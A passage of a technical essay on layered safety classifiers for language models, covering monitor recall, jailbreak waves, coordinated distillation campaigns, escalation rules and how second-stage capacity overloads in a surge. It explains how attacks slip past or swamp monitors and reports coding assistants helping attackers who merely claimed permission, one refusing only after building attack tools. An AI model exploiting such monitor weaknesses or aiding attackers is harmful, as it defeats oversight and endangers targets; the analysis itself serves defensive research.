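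Combining Karne's monitors also helped little, though for a different reason. He focused on 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. Letting either of two monitors flag a request cut the misses to 108 for the best pair, but the pair wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. Loosening the best single monitor to the same 1.8% cut its misses to 116. When Karne held the pair to a 1% false positive rate, it missed 163, slightly more than the single monitor's 153.

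If that pair's errors had been independent, it would have missed 149, so the overlap was only slightly above chance. The main problem was that every monitor was weak on indirect requests. A wave that shifts traffic toward such requests lowers the recall of all the stages at once, even if they don't miss exactly the same ones. In mixed traffic this looks like correlation, because the same requests are easy or hard for every monitor. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, controlling for how readily the unguarded model gave each harmful answer removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs with the guard classifier. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' correlation to shared difficulty, depending on the method.

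A first stage that works on the guarded model's own activations might also share the model's mistakes. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of detecting harm from activations across 15 models. On familiar kinds of data, the detectors ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. On reworded prompts, the figure for a linear probe fell to 81%. With its threshold set to give as many false alarms as the model's own refusals, the probe caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32.1%.

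That probe used activations from the end of the user's request. A detector that used activations from just before the answer caught 44%, but its scores largely tracked whether the model was going to refuse. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer would therefore tend to lower the detector's score.

The main contrary evidence comes from Anthropic's cascade, where the probe and the external classifiers tend to miss different attacks despite training on the same kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, which takes more compute and brought only modest gains. This fits Yang's finding that checks of different types complement each other better than checks of the same type.

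The results are less contradictory than they seem. The probes that Karne and Mishra and colleagues tested examined only the request and learned from a few thousand examples. Anthropic's probe also follows the answer as the model writes it, so it can still react if harmful content appears. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured the agreement on attacks that red-teamers had already collected, and a jailbreak that spreads widely has probably succeeded against the whole system. The Haiku classifier's different strengths also don't help if the probe never escalates the attack.

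### How quickly a technique can spread

How many people use a jailbreak depends on whether they can find it and whether they can make it work. Anthropic includes both factors in the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a draft that it published after redeploying its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks and has four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
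- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

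Discoverability limits how many people can try a technique, while ease of weaponization affects how many of them succeed and how soon. Suppose 20,000 people come across a jailbreak, 5% of them manage to use it, and each of those sends ten requests. They would send 10,000 requests in total, as in the earlier example. If the technique were easy enough for half of the 20,000 to use, the total would be 100,000. If only five people knew about it, the total would be at most 50, however easy it was to use.

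The scale does not predict when a wave will arrive, because a confidential technique can go from the lowest discoverability score to the highest as soon as someone posts it. The overall rating is also a poor guide to the load on a cascade, since a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability is rated 0 however many people use it. That is reasonable for a measure of harm, but thousands of people trying a useless jailbreak could still fill the second stage's queue. The separate scores for discoverability and ease of weaponization are more useful for planning capacity.

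The wave of image requests to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what can happen when a misuse is easy to find and repeat. Users asked Grok's public account on the social network X to undress people in photographs, mostly without needing a jailbreak. The account posted the results, so each image also showed other users what to ask for. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on December 31, 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

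Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 41% of the images in the second period were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%, based on 12,995 sexualized images in a sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* (2026). The group used a broader definition that included men and children, and a slightly longer period. Neither estimate gives the share before the wave, so the change in the base rate is unknown. But even if all the earlier images had been sexualized, the number of sexualized images would have risen almost sixfold. These figures count only images that Grok posted, so they leave out requests it refused. The number of images fell considerably after X restricted the feature to paying users on January 8.

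Weaker evidence suggests that attackers also try to spread jailbreaks for text models within days of a release. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes people offering jailbreaks for several Claude models on Telegram. One day after Fable 5 became public, a forum user claimed to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. People who advertise jailbreaks have reasons to exaggerate, and so may ZeroFox, which sells intelligence about such threats. Anthropic does not consider disclosing a system prompt a cybersecurity risk, so the forum user's claim alone reveals little about the classifiers' recall.

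### Campaigns from many accounts

A coordinated campaign can be larger than a wave of individual users and harder to detect from single requests. The most detailed account from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, roughly 670 per account.

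| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, alternatives to politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Many of the requests would have looked harmless to a classifier that scores one exchange at a time. In an example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such prompts were suspicious because variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Lowering a content classifier's threshold would not help much, because a campaign request and an honest analyst's request can be almost identical, and the classifier would then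 flag both or neither.

The organizers could also change the traffic quickly. In one case, a proxy network (a service that resells access to AI models) ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A developer that had just measured its recall or its base rate on the old model would have had to measure it again on the new one.

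Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies based on IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It competes with all three and uses the episode to argue for chip export controls. It doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted or how much total traffic Claude received, so readers can't calculate the campaigns' share of requests. A cascade that screens for weapons would not have counted these requests as harmful anyway.

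*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers, which were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers usually just stated that they had permission, and the model complied. One model refused to help an operator of denial-of-service attacks, but only after it had built the tools.

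Such requests are hard to separate by wording because a legitimate penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its own systems, would also mention having permission. The account may not help either, since some of the attackers appeared to be using compromised business accounts, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). A surge of attacks from such accounts could look like an increase in legitimate testing by a security firm.

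The logs do not show how common this is. Talos found them because attackers had accidentally exposed them online, and more careful attackers may work differently. Biasini does not report the totals needed to calculate recall or the growth of attacks over time.

### New groups of users

The false positive rate can rise without any additional attacks. In a hypothetical example, a university gives all its chemistry students access to a model, and they soon account for a tenth of its traffic. The first stage escalates 30% of the students' harmless requests, compared with 5.5% for other users, and the second stage flags one in thirty of the students' escalated requests. The students' false positive rate is therefore 1%, compared with 0.05% for other users.

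| Quantity | Before the students arrive | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overall false positive rate | 0.05% | 0.145% |
| Harmless requests flagged per million | 500 | 1,450 |
| Escalation rate | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Flag rate | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| Precision | 16% | 6% |

The base rate stays at 0.01% and recall at 95%, but the flag rate rises about as much as it would if known attacks became ten times more common. The students send a tenth of the requests but receive more than two-thirds of the wrongful flags. The developer may find the overall false positive rate of 0.145% acceptable even though one in a hundred student requests is wrongly blocked.

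Karne took thresholds that flagged 1% of his WildChat prompts and applied them to a second public collection of harmless prompts, LMSYS-Chat-1M. They flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of it, depending on the monitor. Only 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, so the collection with more English had more false alarms. But language may not be the reason, because the collections come from different services and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal information. The comparison shows that a change of audience can double or triple the false positive rate, but it doesn't measure how much worse a cascade treats speakers of any particular language.

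Raising the thresholds to suit the new audience reduces recall. When Karne raised them until the monitors flagged only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, the classifier WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests, up from 177, and one of the probes missed 328, up from 259. If a developer raises the thresholds for all traffic, attackers benefit as well as new users.

Writing style can matter as much as subject. Karne trained one version of a classifier on harmful requests in all three wordings. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts in their original wording, but 16.1% of those he had rewritten indirectly. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it learned to associate that wording with harm. Adding harmless examples with indirect wording reduced the 16.1% rate to 1.1%. The same gap in training data could cause more false flags for users whose language or profession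 favors indirect phrasing, although Karne did not test any such group.

A new product that changes the form of requests can have a similar effect. The Gemini probe that did badly on very long coding prompts would probably produce far more false alarms if its developer launched a tool that attaches whole code repositories to prompts.

A stack of safeguards can also refuse more harmless requests than tests of each safeguard alone would predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard in their stack to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and found that this rate did not carry over to other harmless text. They measured the safeguards one at a time and estimated that the full stack would refuse 60% of the harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Those prompts are harder than everyday traffic because many resemble harmful requests, but the gap shows why a developer should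 test the whole system, not only its parts, on a new group's requests.

For some professions, developers accept a higher rate of wrongful blocks. In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately sets a safety margin by having its classifiers block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5's classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk work such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They are also meant to block penetration testing and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) until Anthropic has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. Whether a blocked penetration test counts as a false positive depends on whether "harmful" describes the request or the sender's intention.

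Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that such refusals can slow or stop an investigation while an attacker is still active, and that security teams should control their own safeguards. It doesn't measure how often this happens, and the firm behind it sells security products. A major cyberattack could bring more requests from attackers who imitate it and, on the same day, more from defenders who analyze it, which could worsen a cascade's recall and false positive rate together.

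Moving the threshold to help one group can shift the false alarms to another. Mishra and colleagues set a probe's threshold using harmless prompts that contained alarming words, so that its false alarm rate on them matched that of the model's own refusals. With this threshold, the probe caught far more harmful requests than the refusals did. But it also flagged 59% of a different group of harmless prompts, written in the style of jailbreaks, while the model refused only 4% of them.

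## Rules for choosing which requests to escalate

The first stage gives each request a score, and the developer decides which scores lead to a second check. The examples so far have used the simplest rule, a fixed threshold. A developer can instead escalate only an uncertain middle range of scores (an uncertainty band), escalate a fixed share of each batch (a quota), or use statistical tests to pick a threshold that keeps escalations within a budget. The four rules can use the same amount of compute on ordinary traffic but behave very differently when adversarial traffic surges.

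The table applies these rules to a hypothetical million requests, of which 100,000 are attacks. As before, 98% of attacks and 5.5% of harmless requests score above the first-stage threshold. The band starts at that threshold and has an upper edge, above which the first stage blocks a request without a second check. In this example, 60% of attacks and 0.02% of harmless requests score above that edge. At a base rate of 0.01%, every rule in the table would escalate about 5.5% of traffic.

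| Rule | What stays constant | Share escalated in the surge | Attacks that pass with no second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Treatment of any given score | 14.75% | 2,000 |
| Uncertainty band | Treatment of any given score | 8.7% | 2,000 |
| Quota of 5.5%, chosen from requests above the threshold | Share escalated | 5.5% | 45,000 to 63,500 |
| Threshold certified on quiet traffic for a 6% budget | Treatment of any given score | 14.75% | 2,000 |

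### When more requests qualify than the quota allows

During the surge, the fixed threshold escalates 98,000 attacks and 49,500 harmless requests, so the second stage has about 2.7 times as much work as before. A 5.5% quota keeps the work constant by escalating only 55,000 of the 147,500 requests that meet the threshold, but the other 92,500 then get no second check.

Suppose the first stage ranks every attack above every harmless request. All the second-stage places then go to attacks, but 43,000 qualifying attacks remain unchecked, along with the 2,000 that scored too low to qualify. If unchecked requests pass and the second stage still catches about 97% of the attacks it receives, the cascade misses about 46,700 attacks instead of 5,000. If the scores can't separate attacks from harmless requests within the qualifying group, the second stage checks a random 37% of that group, and the cascade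 misses about 64,600 attacks.

Better ranking can't solve this, because once the base rate exceeds the quota,

share of attacks escalated ≤ quota / π

A quota that escalates 5.5% of requests can cover at most 55% of attacks when attacks make up 10% of traffic, and at most 27.5% when they make up 20%. The developer could refuse the unchecked requests instead of passing them, and faces the same choice when the second stage runs out of capacity.

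A quota also makes the treatment of one request depend on the others in its batch. An attacker could fill the quota with decoy requests that score high. On a quiet day, the quota still fills up even if few requests need a second check.

### Uncertainty bands and confident mistakes

An uncertainty band reserves the second stage for requests on which it might change the decision. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful and c the cost of a second check. Passing the request has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_false. If the second stage is always right, a check is the cheapest option when

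c / C_miss < p < 1 − c / C_false

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a check, the band runs from 0.01% to 99%, which is far from symmetric around 50%.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that a rule with two thresholds is optimal when the quick check's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 10% of the items with a score of 10% belong to the class in question. A change in the base rate breaks that calibration.

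Kramár and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which requests Google DeepMind's probes should escalate to a language model. One escalates requests that score within a symmetric band around the probe's threshold, and the other searches all pairs of thresholds for the band's edges. The symmetric band is simpler but ignores that false positives and false negatives are not equally harmful. They also found that beyond a certain point, escalating more requests increased the error rate, because the language model was sometimes wrong where the probe was right.

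Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, give a formula for the cost of a symmetric band. Their system, GuardChain, applies text patterns, then an inexpensive classifier, then a small neural network. The classifier escalates a request if its score s lies within a "cascade margin" δ of 0.5, so

escalation rate = P(|s − 0.5| < δ) = ∫ p(s) ds, from 0.5 − δ to 0.5 + δ

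where p(s) is the density of scores in the traffic. Under label shift this becomes πb₁ + (1 − π)b₀, in which b₁ and b₀ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that fall inside the band. Attacks with very high scores add little to the cost because the first stage blocks them itself. Attacks with very low scores also add little, but they pass.

Majhi and colleagues tested this on 3,196 attacks from sources that the classifier had not seen in training. With a margin of 0.15, the full system caught only 40% of them, while the neural network alone caught 97.5%. Most of the attacks never reached the network because the classifier had confidently scored them as harmless. The share that bypassed the network can be at most 60%. Majhi and colleagues report 72%, but that figure counts every attack missed without the network, including 397 that the network then caught.

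Widening the margin helps only with attacks that score near its edges. When Majhi and colleagues widened it from 0.05 to 0.15, F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) rose from 0.48 to 0.57 on unfamiliar attacks and barely changed on familiar ones. A misplaced margin can also escalate too many requests. For toxic language, the classifier's best threshold was 0.15 rather than 0.5, and the standard margin sent 99.5% of samples to the network.

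### Routing by closeness to the median

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, combined a quota with a measure of uncertainty. Their probe used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to find conversations that might lead to significant harm. They scored a whole pool of conversations with the probe, then sent the k% ranked closest to the median to another language model. They averaged the two scores for those conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest. With k at 5.5, the selected conversations would lie between the 47.25th and 52.75th percentiles.

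They used the median because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark where the probe was most uncertain. The median suited their test data because half the conversations were high-stakes, which put it near the boundary between the two classes. A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters did as well when it checked only the 40% of conversations with scores nearest the median as when it checked all of them. Selecting the highest or lowest scores worked less consistently.

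In production traffic with a base rate of 0.01%, the median request is harmless. A rule that escalates the 5.5% of requests around the median would therefore send the most typical requests to the stronger model and leave the suspicious ones to the probe. If attacks rose to 10% of traffic and all scored above the harmless requests, they would occupy the top tenth of the ranking, and the rule would still escalate none of them. The median would move from the 50th percentile of harmless requests to about the 56th, but attacks would not enter the selected range until they made up more than 47% of traffic.

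The probe can still flag those attacks by itself, but nothing then corrects its false alarms. At a 1% false positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, which they considered too low for a monitor whose errors directly affect users. A jailbreak that pushed scores toward the median would put attacks in the selected range, but at most 55,000 of 100,000 such attacks could be escalated.

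A live system has no complete pool of requests to rank, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest estimating the median from recent scores. That estimate would lag at the start of a wave of adversarial traffic. They also say they would not recommend this routing for deployment, where a high-stakes score would itself be the reason to process a request further.

### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, try to remove both the batch and the fixed quota. They also argue that uncertainty is the wrong reason to escalate, since a second check is useful only if the stronger model, which they call the expert, would improve the result. They measure that benefit as the delegation value:

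delegation value = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

In one case, the probe gave a harmless report on a wrist scan a score of 0.05, while the expert wrongly scored it near 1. The delegation value was −0.95, but the report was sent to the expert because it was close to the median. In another case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confidently wrong and the expert was right, so the delegation value was about +1, but the conversation was too far from the median to be escalated.

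Computing the delegation value requires the correct label, which a live system doesn't have. Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the value from the model's activations, and the system escalates a request when the prediction exceeds a threshold. They choose that threshold in four steps:

1. They list 100 candidate thresholds.
2. On one part of the held-out data, they estimate each candidate's escalation rate and performance, and discard candidates that are worse than another overall.
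3. On a separate part, they test the remaining candidates in order, starting with the one that escalates least. Each test starts from the hypothesis that the true escalation rate exceeds the budget, and a candidate passes only if the data reject this at a chosen level, such as 10%. They stop at the first failure.
4. Among the candidates that passed, they take the one that performed best in the second step.

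The testing procedure comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), a general method of risk control, which means choosing settings that keep an average loss below a limit. Pona and colleagues' main setup had about 555 examples for the third step. With a 30% budget, a candidate could pass only if it escalated at most about 152 of them, or 27%. The margin below 30% allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

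This guarantees, with a probability of at least 90% over the draw of calibration data, that the true escalation rate is within the budget. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this kind of guarantee with a weaker one that holds only on average over calibration sets. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data.

Pona and colleagues' method can also do the reverse, guaranteeing a minimum accuracy while escalating as little as possible. In that case, it may find no candidate that passes and return no threshold.

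With Gemma 3 27B as the expert and a budget of 35%, Calibrate-Then-Delegate was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than McKenzie and colleagues' routing. With a weak expert, which was often worse than the probe, the advantage was 6.6 points. With the weak expert and a budget of 80%, a quota sent 80% of requests to the expert, while Calibrate-Then-Delegate sent about 35% and was more accurate.

Pona and colleagues tested the budget guarantee on 500 random splits of their data, with a budget of 30% and an allowed failure rate of 10%. The escalation rate exceeded the budget in 8.6% of trials with the strong expert and 6.6% with the weak one. When they included the filtering in the second step, the figures fell to 3.0% and 4.0%.

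They ran a similar check with a minimum accuracy of 80%, comparing their method with one that accepted any threshold whose observed accuracy met that minimum.

| Result over 500 splits | Calibrate-Then-Delegate | Selection without a statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that produced a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials that missed the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average escalation rate | 45.2% | 20.8% |
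| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The test prevented most failures, but it more than doubled the escalation rate and produced no threshold in a third of trials.

### Where the guarantee stops

All 500 splits came from the same pool, so calibration and test data had the same distribution. The guarantee assumes this, but it isn't true during a surge. A threshold certified on quiet traffic for a 6% budget would escalate 14.75% of requests in the illustrative surge, even if the certification had been flawless.

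At an overall budget of 20%, Pona and colleagues' method escalated 31.8% of conversations from a dataset about online harm but only 7.5% of those from one about using software tools. If live traffic came to resemble the first dataset, escalations would exceed the budget by more than half, even if the classifiers stayed the same.

The test data were also balanced, with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. On such data, a cascade with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate is 80% accurate. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same cascade is only 70% accurate, because almost every request is harmless. A cascade with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate is also 80% accurate on balanced data, but 90% accurate at the 0.01% base rate. A certificate for 80% accuracy on balanced data therefore doesn't determine recall or accuracy on live traffic.

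Predictions of a second check's value may also become outdated. Majhi and colleagues trained a router on familiar attacks to decide which requests needed their neural network. The router beat a fixed band on those attacks, but on text with disguised characters it escalated only 0.4% of requests and had an F1 of 0.31, below the band's 0.39. Pona and colleagues did not test their delegation-value probe on a new jailbreak.

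### Guarantees for traffic that changes

A guarantee can be extended by adding an allowance for the size of the shift. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) bounds the risk on new data by the risk on the old data plus the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The same reasoning applies to escalation rates. Under label shift, the distance is at most the change in the base rate π. If π rises from 0.01% to 10%, the bound on the illustrative escalation rate is 5.5% plus 10 points, or 15.5%, close to the actual 14.75%. But moving from balanced data to a base rate of 0.01% could add 50 points, which would make a 30% budget almost meaningless.

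The developer could also measure the shift and recalibrate when it becomes too large. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports experiments on tool use by language models in which fixed thresholds exceeded a 2% limit on violations once the shift, measured as a distance, reached about 0.41. It proposes recalibrating near that point. The figure applies to those experiments, so the developer would need to find the corresponding figure for the cascade.

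Another option is to choose the threshold before a surge. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certifies one threshold on ordinary data and another on data that imitate a shift, then applies the stricter of the two. This gave the fewest violations, although the paper describes the finding as post hoc and in need of confirmation. In a cascade, which threshold is stricter depends on the constraint. Staying within an escalation budget during a surge requires a higher threshold, but limiting missed attacks may require a lower one. If 10% of requests are attacks, escalating 98% of them takes at least 9.8% of traffic, which no calibration method can fit within a 6% budget.

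Recalibrating for a budget is fairly easy because the developer only has to count escalations in recent traffic. Recalibrating for accuracy or recall requires labels, and during a wave the developer may not yet have labeled examples of the new attack.

With labels, a system can adjust its threshold after every result, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved systems calibrated on one dataset to another. Fixed thresholds and an adaptive method each missed the error target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received the correct answer for every item certified none of the 16, so it gave no false assurance. The adaptive result should be treated with caution because the update rule, as printed, makes it easier to release answers after errors, when it should make it harder.

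Long-run averages can also hide failures at the start of a wave. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) measures errors in the first 50 or 150 steps after a change because every online method it compares has a similar bound on its long-run error. A threshold based on a short window of recent data did as well as the paper's more elaborate weighting.

Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee comes closest to covering a surge, because it makes no assumption about the order or source of the queries. Their algorithm sets two moving thresholds and runs the strong check on every item that scores between them, plus a small random sample of the rest. If a check finds a bad item that scored well enough to pass, the algorithm makes passing harder. It gives each randomly checked item extra weight to represent the unchecked ones.

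In a cascade, the guarantee of Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm would limit the share of harmful requests that pass without a second check, apart from an error term for finite samples. The guarantee assumes the stronger second check is always right, so it wouldn't cover a jailbreak that gets past both checks. Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics and puzzles rather than attacks.

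The random checks would reveal little when attacks are rare. With 100 attacks per million requests and 98% of them escalated, a 1% sample of the rest would find about one missed attack per 50 million requests. If attacks rose to 10% of traffic and a new jailbreak got half of them past the first stage, the same sample would contain about 500 attacks per million requests, enough to move the threshold quickly. The algorithm would then run more strong checks, with no cap on their number. If a developer added a cap, the system could again escalate at most quota / π of the attacks.

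## What happens when the second stage runs out of capacity

Any second stage runs on a limited number of chips, which caps how fast it can check requests. If escalated requests arrive faster than that, a queue forms and some checks miss their deadline. The developer then needs a rule for requests that only the first stage has scored.

### Why a cheaper first stage makes cost more sensitive to surges

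In Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, the first stage used 77% of the compute. Doubling the escalations would double only the other 23%, so total compute would rise by 23%. A single classifier that checks all traffic in full would need no additional compute unless total traffic grew.

The second stage does nearly all the computing in the production system. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a separate classifier needs roughly 20,000 times as much computing per token as the probe, so even if it checks only 5.5% of traffic, it uses more than 1,000 times as much in total as the probe does. Doubling the escalations therefore nearly doubles the system's total computing.

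Even if the production system's overhead doubled, it would rise only from 3.5% to 7% of that of the last-generation pair of classifiers, which is about a quarter of what the earlier two-stage system needs under ordinary traffic. Capacity is the bigger problem, because a developer who buys only enough second-stage hardware for an escalation rate of 5.5% may not be able to add more within minutes of a jailbreak spreading.

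### How delay grows with load

The second stage is usually much slower than the first, even without a queue. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured a cascade that checks the commands an AI agent wants to run. The first-stage classifier took about 4 milliseconds (ms) and sent 42.9% of commands on to a language model judge. The average time across all commands was between 520 and 1,990 ms, depending on the judge, which implies roughly 1.2 to 4.6 seconds for each command the judge checked.

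Queueing adds to this. The simplest formula for the average delay, including the check itself, is

time in system = service time ÷ (1 − utilization)

Utilization is the share of the second stage's capacity in use. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that check times vary randomly, and that one server handles requests in order.

The table applies the formula to the illustrative cascade from the earlier sections, assuming that ordinary traffic uses 60% of the second stage's capacity, total traffic stays constant, and each check takes 1.2 seconds.

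| Base rate | Escalation rate | Utilization | Time in system, in service times | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.5% | 60% | 2.5 | 3 seconds |
| 1% | 6.4% | 70% | 3.3 | 4 seconds |
| 3% | 8.3% | 90% | 10 | 12 seconds |
| 10% | 14.75% | 161% | No limit | Grows throughout the surge |

When the base rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, escalations increase by about 17% and the delay by a third. The second stage reaches capacity at a base rate of about 4%, before the escalation rate has doubled. At 10%, it receives 2.7 times its usual work, and each minute of the surge adds about 36 seconds of work to the queue.

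A real second stage has many chips working in parallel, so delays stay short until utilization is quite high and then rise more abruptly. The formula therefore overstates the delay at 70% utilization, but the limit at 100% is the same.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from the early part of the curve, for a classifier that checks the inputs and outputs of Uber's AI agents. As the load on one chip rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, with utilization below 65%, the median delay stayed between 19 and 25 ms, but the 99th-percentile delay rose from 77 to 104 ms. It passed Uber's 100 ms objective at 30 requests a second. A developer who watches only the median may therefore not notice when checks start to miss their deadlines. The test stopped well short of saturation, where the formula predicts the worst delays.

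### From backlog to self-sustaining overload

A backlog becomes harder to clear when clients time out, because they often resend the request and leave the server with two copies to process. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that normally handles 300 requests a second. Once clients begin to time out, it receives 560 a second, half of them retries, and it can't recover even after the original cause of the backlog is gone.

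Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* summarizes an earlier survey of 22 cases at 11 organizations, in which retries were the most common feedback loop, present in more than half of the cases.

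*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the problem in a small model. A server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request still unanswered after four steps. The server catches up after a modest surge, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even when new requests have fallen back to 30 per step, because the server spends much of its time on retries of requests it has already processed.

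Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested this on real language models using vLLM, a widely used program for running them. Requests arrived at 60% of the system's capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60%. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes and, in some runs, retried up to three times.

- **Without retries:** service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge for the main model tested, Qwen2.5-7B.
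- **With retries:** none of the requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer in time. Each request produced four attempts, which turned a load of 60% into one of 240%.
- **With retries, but stopping work on abandoned attempts:** Qwen2.5-7B answered only 13% to 15% of those requests, and service still did not recover. A typical retry reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its own deadline, so the system began work on it and then threw that work away.

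Recovery depended on the size of the surge. All three models that Zhang and Wang tested recovered from a surge at 1.5 times capacity, despite retries. That surge left a backlog of about 54 seconds of work, well inside the two-minute deadline, while the surge at 2.7 times capacity left about 182 seconds. Zhang and Wang observed a collapse only when the backlog approached or exceeded the deadline.

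The illustrative surge takes the second stage to 1.6 times its capacity, so it is closer to the mild case. But a user will not wait two minutes for a safety check. If checks time out after ten seconds, the wait exceeds that limit about 16 seconds into the surge. If each timed-out check then leads to one retry, the ordinary load rises from 60% to 120% of capacity, and the second stage remains overloaded after the attacks stop.

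Retries can come from the cascade's own software, which may repeat a failed check, or from customers' programs, which may resend a refused request. Attackers add more by rephrasing requests that the cascade refused.

Retry storms also occur in the software that connects applications to language models. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once and switched them to a second provider when the first failed. Retries at fixed intervals repeatedly used up the second provider's rate limit and locked the conversations out. Pandey and Singh also report in *Failure Atlas* (2026) that a momentary fault at a provider caused 25% of requests to fail permanently, because 100 agents retried in step. Making clients wait longer after each failure, with some randomness in the wait, solved the problem.

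Besides retries, caching can also create a feedback loop. Serving software caches its work on the earlier part of a conversation to avoid repeating it. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes a loop in which a surge lowers the share of work that the cache can save, and the system stays slow afterward. It cites another experiment in which a ten-minute surge cut useful output by about 88%. Some safety cascades also depend on such a cache. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the second stage of the safety check reuses almost all of the first stage's processing. If a long queue delayed the second stage until the software had discarded that work, each check would require more computation just when capacity was short, though nobody seems to have tested this.

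### Choices when a check misses its deadline

In the illustrative surge, 147,500 of a million requests qualify for a second check, and about two-thirds of those are attacks. The second stage can check about 91,800 in time, leaving 55,700 unchecked. If the system picks requests to check at random, about 37,000 of the unchecked requests are attacks and 18,700 are harmless.

The developer has at least five options for requests the second stage can't check. The developer can let them through (fail open), refuse them (fail closed), or let the first stage decide alone, with a higher threshold for blocking than for escalating. The other two options are to send the requests to a less capable model (fallback) or to let the model answer at once and check the requests later (delayed review). The table leaves out retries, and for the third option it uses the earlier assumption that 60% of attacks and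 0.02% of harmless requests score above the first stage's blocking threshold.

| Option for unchecked requests | Attacks that the main model answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 40,900 | 280 |
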